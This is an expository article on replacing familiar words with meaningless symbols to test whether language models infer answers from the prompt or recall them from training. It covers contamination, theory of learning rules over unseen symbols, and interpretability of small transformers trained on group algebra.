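# Semantically empty symbols as a test of in-context inference against memorized knowledge

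## What empty symbols are meant to separate

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Users give the trained model a prompt, which may be a question, or a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. When the model answers correctly, it may have inferred the answer from the prompt, or it may have learned the answer, or something close to it, during training. To find out which, researchers replace familiar words in the prompt with symbols that mean nothing, such as *tltezi* or *flixate*, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

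In-context learning occurs when a model uses information in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights. Prior knowledge is what the model learned in training, including word meanings, facts, familiar types of task and memorized items. Models use both on nearly every real prompt.

Much of the prior knowledge comes with the words themselves. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers set by training. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) note that the embedding of "Queen" already encodes that a queen is female, and the embedding of "108" that the number is divisible by two. The token itself is only an entry in the vocabulary. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that if someone shuffles the whole vocabulary, and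 shuffles the embeddings and matching output weights in the same way, the model will give the shuffled text exactly the probability it gave the original. An empty-symbol experiment changes the text but not the weights, so a new symbol lacks the meaning that the old word's embedding supplied.

### Why a correct answer leaves its source open

A prompt might contain three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with no label. If the model correctly writes "negative", that same output could have several explanations. The model may have inferred from the three examples what the labels stand for. It may have needed no examples, because the fourth review contains the word "dreadful", which goes with "negative" in ordinary English. Or the fourth review may come from a public dataset and have appeared in the training data with its label.

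Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a single accuracy figure on benchmarks, the standard problem sets used to compare models, can combine items that test different abilities. One popular benchmark asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model cannot derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question and must already know the term. Another asks where Sammy might go to be "where the people were", and a model can pick the option "populated areas" just by associating it with "people". Other items require a search through several steps. As a remedy, Nwadike and colleagues favour inspecting the model's written reasoning, whereas renaming changes the problem itself.

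### The logic of renaming

Let *x* be a problem, *f* an ideal solver and π a one-to-one renaming, which gives each name one new name everywhere it appears. Then

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

Solving the renamed problem gives the renamed solution, a property mathematicians call equivariance. Suppose that every baker is a swimmer and that Mara is a baker. A solver asked who must be a swimmer answers "Mara". If the renaming π turns Mara into Tovi, the answer has to become "Tovi", and nothing else about the solution may change. A solver that relies on structure alone should therefore score the same on the original and renamed versions of a test.

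Logicians call the relation between the two versions alpha-equivalence. The expressions λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 both describe the function that adds one, so the choice of letter doesn't matter. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) design a variant of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and prove that the equation above holds for it. They require that only interchangeable symbols be renamed, such as variables or the names of propositions, and this condition matters for every experiment of this kind. The plus sign and the word "every" have fixed meanings, so they must stay the same. Conventional planning programs also meet the standard, since Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that disguising the names in a planning problem does not affect them.

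Işık and Li measure how close a model comes to satisfying the equation. They pose several renamed versions of one problem, translate the answers back into the original names and count the different answers. With *n* versions and *u* different answers, the measure is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). For ten versions, a single shared answer gives 1, four different answers give about 0.67, and ten different answers give 0. A model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 1, so this measure of consistency has to be used with a measure of correctness. Most benchmark studies use a coarser measure, the renaming drop, which is the score on the original problems minus the score on the renamed ones. The drop can be zero even if a model fails one set of problems under the old names and a different set of equal size under the new names.

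Reading the drop as a sign of memorization also assumes that the renamed problem is just as hard as the original for a solver with no memory of the original. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) state this assumption openly in *ALIAS*, but it is easy to doubt. Random names break into more tokens than ordinary words, which makes the text longer, and they lack the hints that names like *door* or *counter* give about what a thing is for. Any part of the drop caused by these difficulties would also appear on problems the model never saw. Bisharat and colleagues found such an effect when they controlled the training exposure themselves.

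### Labels, names and whole vocabularies

Researchers substitute empty symbols in different places, and what the test can isolate depends on where they do it. Here is a small puzzle: "Every baker is a swimmer. Mara is a baker. Is Mara a swimmer?" The answer is "yes".

An experimenter can leave the puzzle unchanged and replace only the answer labels, so that "quon" stands for "yes" and "brell" for "no". The prompt must then include some solved puzzles, because the model has no other way to tell which label is which. The puzzle is still in English, so the model only has to learn from the prompt which arbitrary word stands for each conclusion it can already reach.

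Replacing the names inside the problem turns it into "Every vosk is a trelb. Tovi is a vosk. Is Tovi a trelb?" This version needs no solved examples. The words "every", "is" and "a" still express the logic, and the equation applies in full. The model can't use what it knew about bakers, though that knowledge was of little use in the original puzzle either.

If the experimenter replaces the whole vocabulary, the puzzle reads: "Plen vosk ri mo trelb. Tovi ri mo vosk. Ri Tovi mo trelb?" The equation doesn't cover this case, because "every" was not an interchangeable symbol. Knowing English and reasoning perfectly would not be enough to answer the question. The model would also have to learn what "plen" does, either from sufficient examples in the prompt or from word order and repetition, which can reveal the meaning up to a point. A model that fails may have failed to learn a small language,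 in which case the puzzle hasn't tested its logic.

### Kinds of empty symbol

Psychologists faced the problem of finding a truly meaningless symbol in the nineteenth century. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), wanted to study memorization without the associations that poems and stories evoke, so he assembled about 2,300 syllables, each a vowel sound between two consonants, and learned random series of them by heart. The series were far less uniform than he had hoped, with "almost incomprehensible variations" in difficulty that were at least as wide as those he found when learning cantos of Byron's *Don Juan*. He suspected that habits of the mother tongue made some letter combinations easier than others. In the 1920s J. A. Glaze asked students which syllables meant something to them, and the share who said yes became a standard measure of how empty a syllable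 was. Later psycholinguists turned to pseudowords, pronounceable letter strings with no dictionary meaning, and timed how long people took to tell them apart from real words.

Experiments on language models use four kinds of symbol: random strings, pseudowords, single letters, and familiar words in a sense that has nothing to do with their usual one. Most of them appear side by side in a study of Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave the actions and the relations between blocks many alternative sets of names and tested QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. A selection of their results:

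| Kind of name | Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | pick up, put down, stack, unstack | 0.96 |
| Random strings | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 0.65 |
| Familiar words, loosely related | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 0.48 |
| Pseudowords | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 0.29 |
| Familiar words, nearly opposite in sense | release, grasp, separate, combine | 0.07 |
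| Familiar words from gardening | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 0.05 |

The puzzle has the same structure in every row, so the spread from 0.05 to 0.65 comes from the choice of names. Kharlapenko and colleagues think that words which form a coherent scene are the hardest to detach from their meanings. The gardening words fit that idea, although a set of cooking words reached 0.27, better than several sets with no common theme. Misleading words remove prior knowledge and also supply wrong prior knowledge, so a low score partly measures how well a model ignores the wrong knowledge.

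QwQ-32B scored high on random strings because it recognized the puzzle. In its written reasoning, it identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions, using about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. This is re-identification, in which a model recognizes a familiar problem from its structure after the names have changed, and here it happened with the symbols that looked emptiest. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that some disguised version of the puzzle was in the training data. The order of difficulty also varies across models. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4, given one worked example, solved 26 of 600 puzzles with misleading words (which they call "deceptive") and 12 of 600 with random strings ("randomized").

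Pseudowords can carry some meaning. *Grample* sounds a little like "grapple" and "trample", and such resemblances have measurable effects on people. A tokenizer can create similar associations. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) describes how GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented Italian word *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, a real diminutive ending, but splits *silargloipe* into four pieces that suggest nothing. The study concludes overall that models show little of the human sensitivity to such word parts, which reduces the problem. Single letters are short and seldom split, but many have customary roles in mathematics, such as *x* for an unknown and *n* for a whole number. Todd and colleagues avoid these associations by training small models from scratch and reassigning every symbol's meaning in each new sequence, so that no symbol acquires a lasting meaning.

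### Four senses of "prior"

When researchers write that a model relied on its "prior", they may mean any of four things, and renaming the symbols affects some of them more than others.

The most obvious kind of memorized knowledge to separate from in-context inference is word meaning, which embeddings supply. Consistent renaming removes this meaning for the names it replaces, provided the new symbols are empty.

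Knowledge of the task family is harder to remove, because renaming the symbols leaves the format unchanged. The ARC benchmarks consist of small puzzles in which each cell of a grid holds one of ten values, which people usually see as colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that their test software sends models bare grids of integers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's own colour code. The model recognised the task family from the format, even though the digits were given no meaning.

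Memory of the method is knowing how to solve a certain type of problem. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how strongly each of five million training documents had influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For simple mathematical questions, it almost never did. The most influential documents for those questions tended to demonstrate a procedure, such as how to compute a slope, and the same documents influenced answers to many questions of the same type. The evidence covers only easy school mathematics and a sample of the training data, but it is a good illustration of knowledge that comes from training without being a stored answer. Renaming does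 not remove this knowledge, and most testers would not want it to, since a student who has learned to solve linear equations also uses a remembered method.

Contamination tests try to detect memory of the item, meaning that the model has seen this very problem and its solution. Renaming the symbols breaks the word-for-word match that simple recall depends on, but the model may still recognize the problem, as QwQ-32B did with Blocksworld. When the answer contains no renamed symbol, as with "yes" or a number, the renaming π leaves it unchanged, so a model that recognizes the problem can repeat the remembered answer without translating it.

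When symbols are renamed, a model's score can drop because the original words' meaning is lost, even if the model had memorized none of the test items. The score can also hold steady when the model already knows the problem family and the solution method thoroughly.

### Contamination by items and by relatives

The same difference appears in contamination, the presence in training data of test items or many close relatives of them. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes test data contamination, in which the training data include the test examples and their answers, from task contamination, in which they include other examples of the same task, so that a model assumed to be new to the task has already been trained on it. Nwadike and colleagues offer the intuition that a model may have to reason through a school mathematics problem if it has seen only three others of that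 style, but may complete it by habit if it has seen 10,000.

Training on items similar to those in a benchmark can raise scores as much as training on the benchmark items themselves. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half the items of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and about as much on the unseen half. Training on reworded versions with the same underlying logic worked as well as training on exact copies. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact copies raised scores on the seen half by 17 points, and training on reworded versions raised scores on the unseen half by 7. The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though the comparison for MuSR was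 weak because the model started near chance on the related test.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate of a test item if the two share a logical structure, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A consistently renamed problem shares its original's logical structure in this way. If a model has practised on hundreds of problems with that structure, the practice can raise its score on both the original and the renamed version, leaving little or no drop between them.

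## What theory says about learning rules over unseen symbols

An ideal solver gives matching answers when someone renames the symbols in a problem. Whether training can produce such a solver depends on the learning algorithm and on how the symbols are represented. Much of the theory starts from the simple rule that a two-letter word is good if its letters are the same and bad if they differ. A learner trains on rated examples that use only the letters A to X, such as AA (good) and AG (bad), and then has to rate YY and YZ.

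### Why some learners cannot tell YY from YZ

Many learning algorithms have to give YY and YZ the same rating, as Tupper and Shahriari proved in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016). Write L(D, w) for the rating that an algorithm gives the word w after training on the data D. Let σ be a transformation that affects only the second letter of a word, where it changes Y to Z and Z to Y. It turns YY into YZ and leaves AG as it is. The proof needs two conditions:

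1. σ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the training data unchanged, which is true here because no training word contains Y or Z.
2. L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w). Transforming the training data and the test word together leaves the rating unchanged. This is true if nothing in the algorithm favours one second letter over another.

It follows that

L(D, YY) = L(σ(D), σ(YY)) = L(D, YZ).

The first step uses condition 2 and the second uses condition 1. An algorithm that gives the two words the same rating must be wrong about at least one of them. Adding more training words made from A to X would not help, because condition 1 would still hold.

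Neural networks start from random weights, so a single training run might rate YY above YZ by luck. Tupper and Shahriari prove that for such algorithms the two ratings are equal on average over many runs.

Condition 2 holds for a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Such networks often receive each letter as a one-hot code of 26 numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so a two-letter word takes 52 inputs. The input for "Y in second position" is 0 in every training example, so training never changes the weights attached to it, and they stay random. The same is true for Z, so the two inputs are interchangeable on average. When Tupper and Shahriari trained networks on the 24 doubled letters and 48 mismatched words, the ratings from a network with one hidden layer were near 1 for AA but only about 0.3 for YY and ZZ, no better than for the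 mismatched test words. Adding hidden layers made no difference.

### Which codes and training methods the proof covers

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, worked out when condition 2 holds for stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, and Adam is a popular variant that scales the adjustment separately for each weight. Whether the condition holds depends on what σ does to the numbers that represent a word.

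| Code for the letters | Effect of σ on the input | Training methods for which failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Exchanges two entries | Gradient descent and Adam |
| Vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other | Reflects the vector | Gradient descent |
| Overlapping patterns of bits | No special form | None that is realistic |

Adam is not in the second row because it scales each weight separately, which is compatible with swapping two entries but not with a general reflection. The guarantees for gradient descent hold with or without the usual penalty on large weights.

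In their experiments, networks with either of the first two codes showed no sign of learning the rule for Y and Z. With overlapping codes, in which each letter switches on three of 26 bits, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though far from perfectly. Tupper and Shahriari had also tried overlapping codes, but their networks gave all four words the same high rating, so overlap allows generalization but doesn't guarantee it. Brugiapaglia and colleagues then replaced the letters with photographs of handwritten digits. A separate vision network converted each digit into ten probabilities, which were passed to the network learning the rule. The better the vision network was trained, the closer its output came to a one-hot code. The network learning the rule, which had trained only on 0 to 7, then did worse at recognizing 88 and 99 as matching pairs.

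The geometry explains why overlap matters. A reflection or rotation can exchange Y and Z while leaving the other letters in place only if Y and Z are equally similar to every training letter. One-hot codes guarantee this, since no letter resembles any other. Random vectors of ordinary decimal numbers almost never satisfy it. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, used random vectors of this kind and found that fully connected networks could judge sameness for symbols absent from training. They also wrote down a solution with just four hidden units. If s(z) is the sum of the entries of the vector z, the network computes

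f(z, z′) = |s(z) + s(z′)| − k·|s(z) − s(z′)|

and answers "same" when the result is positive. For identical symbols the second term vanishes. For different symbols the answer is right with probability (2/π)·arctan(k), which is about 94 percent for k = 10.

Networks came close to this solution and needed few training symbols when training substantially changed their hidden layer. When the hidden layer barely changed, the number of symbols needed grew, at worst, with the square of the vectors' length. The impossibility result therefore applies to a network together with its symbol encoding, and it doesn't conflict with experiments in which fully connected networks learn rules such as ABA.

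### How attention can detect sameness

A transformer uses the same embedding for a token wherever it appears. The proof therefore doesn't apply to it, because σ changes Y to Z in the second position only, and a shared embedding table cannot do this. Exchanging Y and Z in both positions still doesn't affect the algorithm, but it turns YY into ZZ, which should get the same rating anyway.

A network that the proof doesn't cover can still fail. Brugiapaglia and colleagues also tested LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same input weights to each. The LSTMs failed on Y and Z with one-hot codes too.

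What attention adds is a direct comparison between positions. An attention head is a component that copies information from some earlier positions to the current one, and it decides how much to copy from each by computing a score from the two embeddings. In the simplest case the score is their dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. A vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself, while two long random vectors have a dot product close to 0. The scores for every pair of positions in a two-letter word are then roughly

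| Word | First with first | First with second | Second with second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA or YY | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AG or YZ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores for YY match those for AA even if Y's embedding still has its random starting value. If later layers learn from AA and AG how to use the middle column, they can rate YY and YZ correctly.

### Template tasks and the need for diverse data

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that a simplified transformer can learn a large family of such rules. They define a template as a string in which some positions hold wildcards, written as Greek letters. Replacing each wildcard with a distinct token produces an example, whose label depends only on the template. The rule about two-letter words has the templates αα, labelled +1, and αβ, labelled −1. In another task, the short program "α =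 1; β = −1; print(α)" has the label +1, and the same program ending in "print(β)" has the label −1. The test programs use variable names that never occur in training.

For n training examples, the gap between the model's output and the correct label is at most

C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn), where C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings. The quantity ρ measures the diversity of the data: it is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one token appears as a substitute in a template. If the two letters of αβ come evenly from an alphabet of 24, each letter has a 2 in 24 chance of appearing, so ρ = 12. Piling up examples shrinks the first term but leaves the second alone. Halving the second term takes four times as many letters.

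The proof covers a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which training changes only the final layer, while all other weights, including those in attention, keep their random initial values. Such a model labels a new string by its similarity to the training strings, and this similarity depends partly on which positions within each string hold the same token. A new doubled word therefore resembles the training set in about the same way as the old doubled words did, and it gets roughly their average label. In the corresponding model of a fully connected network, similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same token in both strings. AA shares no tokens with BB or BC, so the model cannot use it to tell BB from BC.

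Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove, using the same kind of symmetry argument as Tupper and Shahriari, that fully connected networks fail however long they train. With labels of +1 and −1, the expected squared error on at least one of the two kinds of word is never below 1, the error a network would get by always answering 0. Their abstract describes this as a failure of "classical fully-connected networks", but the theorem assumes one-hot inputs and templates made entirely of wildcards. It therefore doesn't cover Tong and Pehlevan's networks, which use random vectors.

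The evidence for ordinary transformers with all layers trained is experimental. Accuracy on new variable names rose with the number of training programs, though the model needed a great many for such a simple task. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added a multiple of the identity matrix to the matrix that each attention head uses to compare embeddings, which makes plain dot products easier to use. This change added one trainable number per head and cut the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks.

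Diversity is a rough guide to how much data is enough. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) extended the theory from numerical outputs to choosing among fixed labels, and looked at accidental overlaps, in which two training examples share a substituted token. With 24 letters, two αβ words share at least one letter about 16 percent of the time; with 1,000 letters, about 0.4 percent. Two datasets with the same ρ and the same number of overlaps can still give different results, depending on which templates the overlaps connect and whether they are concentrated in a few examples. Fixed words such as "if" and "print" also make examples more similar, however large the vocabulary is. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes that only the last layer is trained.

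### When the answer is an unseen symbol

To rate YY, a model only has to output one of two familiar labels. Many renamed problems require more, because the answer itself may be a new name, such as "Tovi" when the question is who swims. The simplest such task is copying, where the model is given the token α and must output α.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues informally summarize their result as saying that large transformers fail at this. Their theorem is narrower and covers a model with a single attention layer at the very start of training. It shows that as the embedding dimension grows, progress on the training tokens brings almost no progress on an unseen one. This is because each training token changes the weights in a direction tied to its own embedding, and in a space of many dimensions, a new token's embedding is at nearly right angles to all of those directions.

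The repair adds b times the identity matrix to the matrix that determines what a head copies, where b is one trainable number per head. Raising b makes the head pass on whatever embedding it attends to, so what the model learns from copying A also applies to D. With this change, the error on unseen tokens provably starts to fall along with the training error. The similar change to the comparison matrix speeds up learning but does not fix copying.

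Copying a single symbol is still easier than keeping several apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found a further obstacle in the output vectors, one per token, against which a model compares its internal state to choose the next token. Training pushes down the scores of all tokens that are never the right answer, and it does so in much the same way for each. Lazić and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

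1 − λη + ηr²p,

where η is the step size, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights, r a limit on the length of the internal state, and p the highest probability that the model gives either unseen token on the training data. As the model fits its data, p approaches 0, the factor drops below 1, and the vectors draw together. Many transformers use the same vectors as embeddings, so the unseen tokens become hard to distinguish on the way in as well.

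Lazić and colleagues tested this with ten-layer transformers trained on logic problems of the form "If A then B", in which the model writes out its reasoning. A standard transformer failed when even one symbol was unseen, either skipping it or writing a familiar symbol in its place. With a version of the copying repair, the model could solve problems with one unseen symbol if the training vocabulary was large. It kept this ability to the end of training only with the largest of the four vocabularies tried, which ranged from 150 to 9,600 symbols. When every symbol was unseen, the repair alone failed at all four sizes. Models did generalize when the embeddings were frozen at their random starting values. They also generalized when the embeddings were reset every 100 steps, provided the training symbols were diverse enough or the model had the copying repair.

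Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, their embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters as symbols, and in about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

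### Unseen tokens and known tokens in new roles

The theorems are about tokens that never occur in training, but most renaming experiments on large language models use tokens that do. A tokenizer splits a string like *tltezi* into pieces that occur in other words, so the model has a trained embedding for each piece and has learned to output it. Only the combination and its role in the problem are new. The small algebra models of Todd and colleagues also use tokens that are common in training, with meanings that change from one sequence to the next. A model may fail on an unseen token because of collapsed vectors, and on a known token in a new role because an old association still affects its output.

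In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested separately how models handle familiar words in new roles and how they handle entirely new tokens. They took copies of BERT, an early language model, saved at many points during training, and trained a small classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal activity. One set of test sentences put known words in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog". Another put random embeddings in both places, so that only the sentence structure could identify the noun. Accuracy on the random embeddings peaked early in training and then fell to chance. With the misplaced words, the model shifted more slowly from relying on position to relying on the word itself. Small models trained on an artificial version of the task usually still made some use of context for misplaced words after they had lost the ability to handle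 random embeddings. A model can therefore handle familiar tokens in new roles even when it can't handle a new token.

Diverse training data also help models handle tokens in new roles. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on data that varied in how consistently each token filled one role in a rule, then tested with those roles reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models generalized well if the training data did not tie tokens to particular roles and failed if each token always filled the same role. Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when each token had filled only one role in training.

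## Transformers trained on algebra with symbols that change meaning

Todd and colleagues trained small transformers on algebra sequences in which the letters change meaning from one sequence to the next, so the models never learn a fixed role for any letter. The researchers tested what such models could learn, then examined the internals of one to find out how it reached its answers.

### Groups and the training data

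A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. For example, three rotations leave an equilateral triangle looking the same: no turn, a third of a turn and two thirds of a turn. Doing one after another always amounts to one of the three. If the rotations are a, k and m, and km means "k combined with m", the complete table is

| | a | k | m |
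|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | k | m |
| k | k | m | a |
| m | m | a | k |

Every group obeys three laws. The operation is associative, meaning that (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity (a in the table), leaves every element unchanged. Each element also has an inverse that undoes it. These laws imply that each row and column of the table contains every element exactly once. If xy and xz were equal, undoing x would show that y and z were equal too, which is called the cancellation law.

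The training data came from 11 groups. Eight are cyclic groups, which work like addition on clocks with three to ten hours. The other three are dihedral groups, made up of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Order matters in a dihedral group. For example, rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first.

To make a sequence, a program picks one of these groups at random and often adds more, up to a total of 16 elements. It randomly assigns each element its own letter from a fixed set of 16. Then it writes 200 randomly chosen facts, such as "km=a", separated by commas. Each sequence gets a new choice of groups and a new assignment of letters, so only the equals sign and the comma always mean the same thing. The letter g, for example, might be the identity in one sequence and a quarter turn in another.

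The main model has four layers with eight attention heads each and represents each token with 1,024 numbers, which gives about 50 million weights if the layers have the usual proportions. It was trained on ordinary next-token prediction, and most runs converged within 75,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or fewer than ten million sequences. The eight-hour clock alone has about 130 million different tables over 16 letters, so the model can't have succeeded by memorizing whole tables. In effect, randomly reassigning the symbols trains the model to satisfy f(π(x)) = π(f(x)), which means that renaming the symbols in a problem should rename the answer in the same way.

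### An example by hand

Suppose a sequence drawn from the triangle's rotations contains the facts am=m and kk=m and ends with the query "km=". The first fact shows that a is the identity, since only the identity leaves another element unchanged, so ka=k. The row for k now contains k and m, and because each row contains every element once, the remaining entry, km, must be a.

This holds only if a, k and m are the whole group. On a four-hour clock, let a be 0, k be 1 and m be 2. Then am=m and kk=m are still true, but km is 3, a fourth element with its own letter. Two facts can't rule out a fourth element, but a long sequence can, because the element would soon appear in a fact with one of the other three.

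The argument doesn't rely on any prior meaning of the letters, but it does rely on knowing that the facts come from a group. If the operation could be anything, km could be a, k or m. The model has to learn the group laws from millions of sequences, and it then applies them to every new prompt. Empty letters therefore remove prior knowledge of what the tokens mean but leave prior knowledge of the task family in place.

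### Accuracy and transfer to new structures

A random sequence is an easy test because most queries repeat an earlier fact. The model could copy the answer about 45 percent of the time at the 50th fact and about 90 percent of the time at the 200th. So Todd and colleagues also tested the model on sequences in which neither the query xy nor its reverse yx had appeared before. Accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly and ended close to perfect.

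Larger groups need more facts. Reaching near-perfect accuracy took about 200 facts for the symmetries of the pentagon, a group of ten elements, and 75 to 100 for the two smaller dihedral groups. More facts didn't always help, since accuracy on the three-element group began to fall after 25.

The model also had to handle structures absent from its training: three of the five different groups with eight elements, as well as semigroups, quasigroups and magmas. A semigroup is associative but may lack an identity and inverses. In a quasigroup's operation table, each element appears once in every row and column, but the operation need not be associative. A magma can have any operation table.

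| Structure | Laws it must obey | Accuracy when copying is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Three unseen groups of eight elements | All group laws | Near perfect |
| Semigroup | Associativity | High |
| Quasigroup | Each element once per row and column | At most about 50 percent |
| Magma | None | Near zero |

The result on unseen groups is good evidence that the model learned laws that hold across groups, not just the patterns of 11 particular ones. The model fails on magmas, but even an ideal solver could only guess there, because the other entries in an arbitrary table give no information about the missing one.

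The quasigroup score falls further short of what is possible. A quasigroup of eight elements has 64 products, so 200 random facts would nearly always be enough to determine a missing product by elimination. On the sequences where elimination gives a unique answer, the model reached up to 100 percent with around 50 facts. This suggests that it can apply the cancellation law outside groups, though less reliably in long sequences. The semigroup result is harder to interpret. In many small semigroups, a few elements account for most of the products, so a high score need not depend on associativity.

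### Five ways to find an answer

Several methods can give the right answer to the same query. If a sequence contains both dp=p and dc=c, a model asked for dp could copy the first fact or infer from the second that d is the identity. Todd and colleagues considered five methods and built a separate set of test sequences for each. Each set contains the facts its method needs, and the sets for methods other than copying leave out repeats of the query.

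The first method copies an earlier xy=z, and the second copies the reversed fact yx=z. In the third, the solver recognizes that x or y is the identity and answers with the other letter. Cancellation lists the letters that belong to the group and removes those that already appear as answers in the row of x or the column of y. Association combines several facts, so given gh=y, xg=f and fh=z, a solver can reason that xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z.

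They also wrote a short program for each method and counted the queries it could answer, averaged over sequence lengths. They ran the programs in the order of the table and credited each one only with queries that the earlier programs had not solved.

| Method | Share of ordinary training queries | Share of queries without copying | Model's accuracy on the method's own test, 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
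| Copying | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Copying the reversed fact | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Identity | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Association | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% |
| All five programs | 90.4% | 84.7% | |
| The model itself | 92.4% | 87.3% | |

In the harder setting, the programs come within three points of the model. But this comparison uses what each method could solve, and the model is much worse than the program at association. If the model's 60 percent accuracy applies to the 16.9 percent of queries that need association, about nine points of its score come from somewhere else. It may be ruling out some letters and guessing well among the rest.

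Accuracy on association also varies a lot, from 65 percent with five facts to 40 percent with 200. When Todd and colleagues varied the size of the model, association accuracy ranged from 52 to 88 percent among the models that had learned the task, and adding layers did not consistently help. Another run with the same dimensions as the main model reached 86 percent. Only a small share of training queries require association, so learning it well does little to reduce the training loss. Accuracy on cancellation also drops in long sequences, from 97 percent with 50 facts to 76 percent with 200.

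### Tracing the methods inside the model

A high score on a test designed for a particular method is only indirect evidence that the model uses that method. For direct evidence, Todd and colleagues used activation patching, copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which component causes an output. They ran the model on a sequence where it could copy the answer, saved the output of one attention head at the final equals sign, and inserted it into a run where copying was impossible. Then they measured how much the probability of the copied letter rose.

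One head in the last layer raised it by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head stood out for copying a reversed fact, with a rise of 0.48. The head finds an earlier fact that matches the query and raises the score of the letter after the equals sign. If both the exact fact and its reverse are available, it favors the exact one.

This head copies answers whether or not they are valid. When the researchers added a false fact, so that the sequence gave two different answers for the same product, the head raised the scores of both. In dihedral groups, xy and yx often differ. On reversed facts from those groups, the letter whose score the head raised most was correct only 32.5 percent of the time, although 97 percent of the time it was the letter the head had attended to. Other parts of the model have to correct these errors.

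Identity recognition combines two operations. Suppose the query is "ek=" and e is the identity. One head raises the scores of both e and k. The copying head attends to earlier facts that show e is the identity and lowers the score of e, which leaves k as the answer.

To test the first operation, Todd and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates identity queries from all the others. They then pushed the activity along that direction on 5,000 queries without an identity element. The model answered with one of the query's own two letters 99.2 percent of the time, even though neither could be right, and gave the two nearly equal scores. When the researchers also added a false fact in which the first letter acted as an identity, the model chose the second letter 96.1 percent of the time. With a false fact about the second letter instead, it chose the first 79.6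 percent of the time. Without any push, a false identity fact usually made the model answer an ordinary query wrongly, and pushing in the opposite direction restored the right answer in 97 percent of cases.

Several heads perform cancellation. One head gives 74 percent of its attention to answers from facts that share the query's first letter, and another gives 57 percent to answers from facts that share its second letter. Both lower the scores of the letters they attend to. In the example above, the group consists of a, k and m. The row for k already contains k and m, so only a keeps a high score.

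The researchers trained a projection for each of two sets, the group's members and the letters already ruled out, to pick out a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output. When they swapped that part between two sequences, the model gave the answer obtained by removing one sequence's ruled-out letters from the other's group members in more than 99 percent of cases. A search like this could in principle find a part of the activity that simply forces the desired output. That is less likely here because most other places in the model gave little control, and the part found for one set couldn't do the job of the other. The projection for ruled-out letters worked only about 75 percent of the time until the researchers left out identity queries, which supports the view that the model handles those queries by a separate mechanism.

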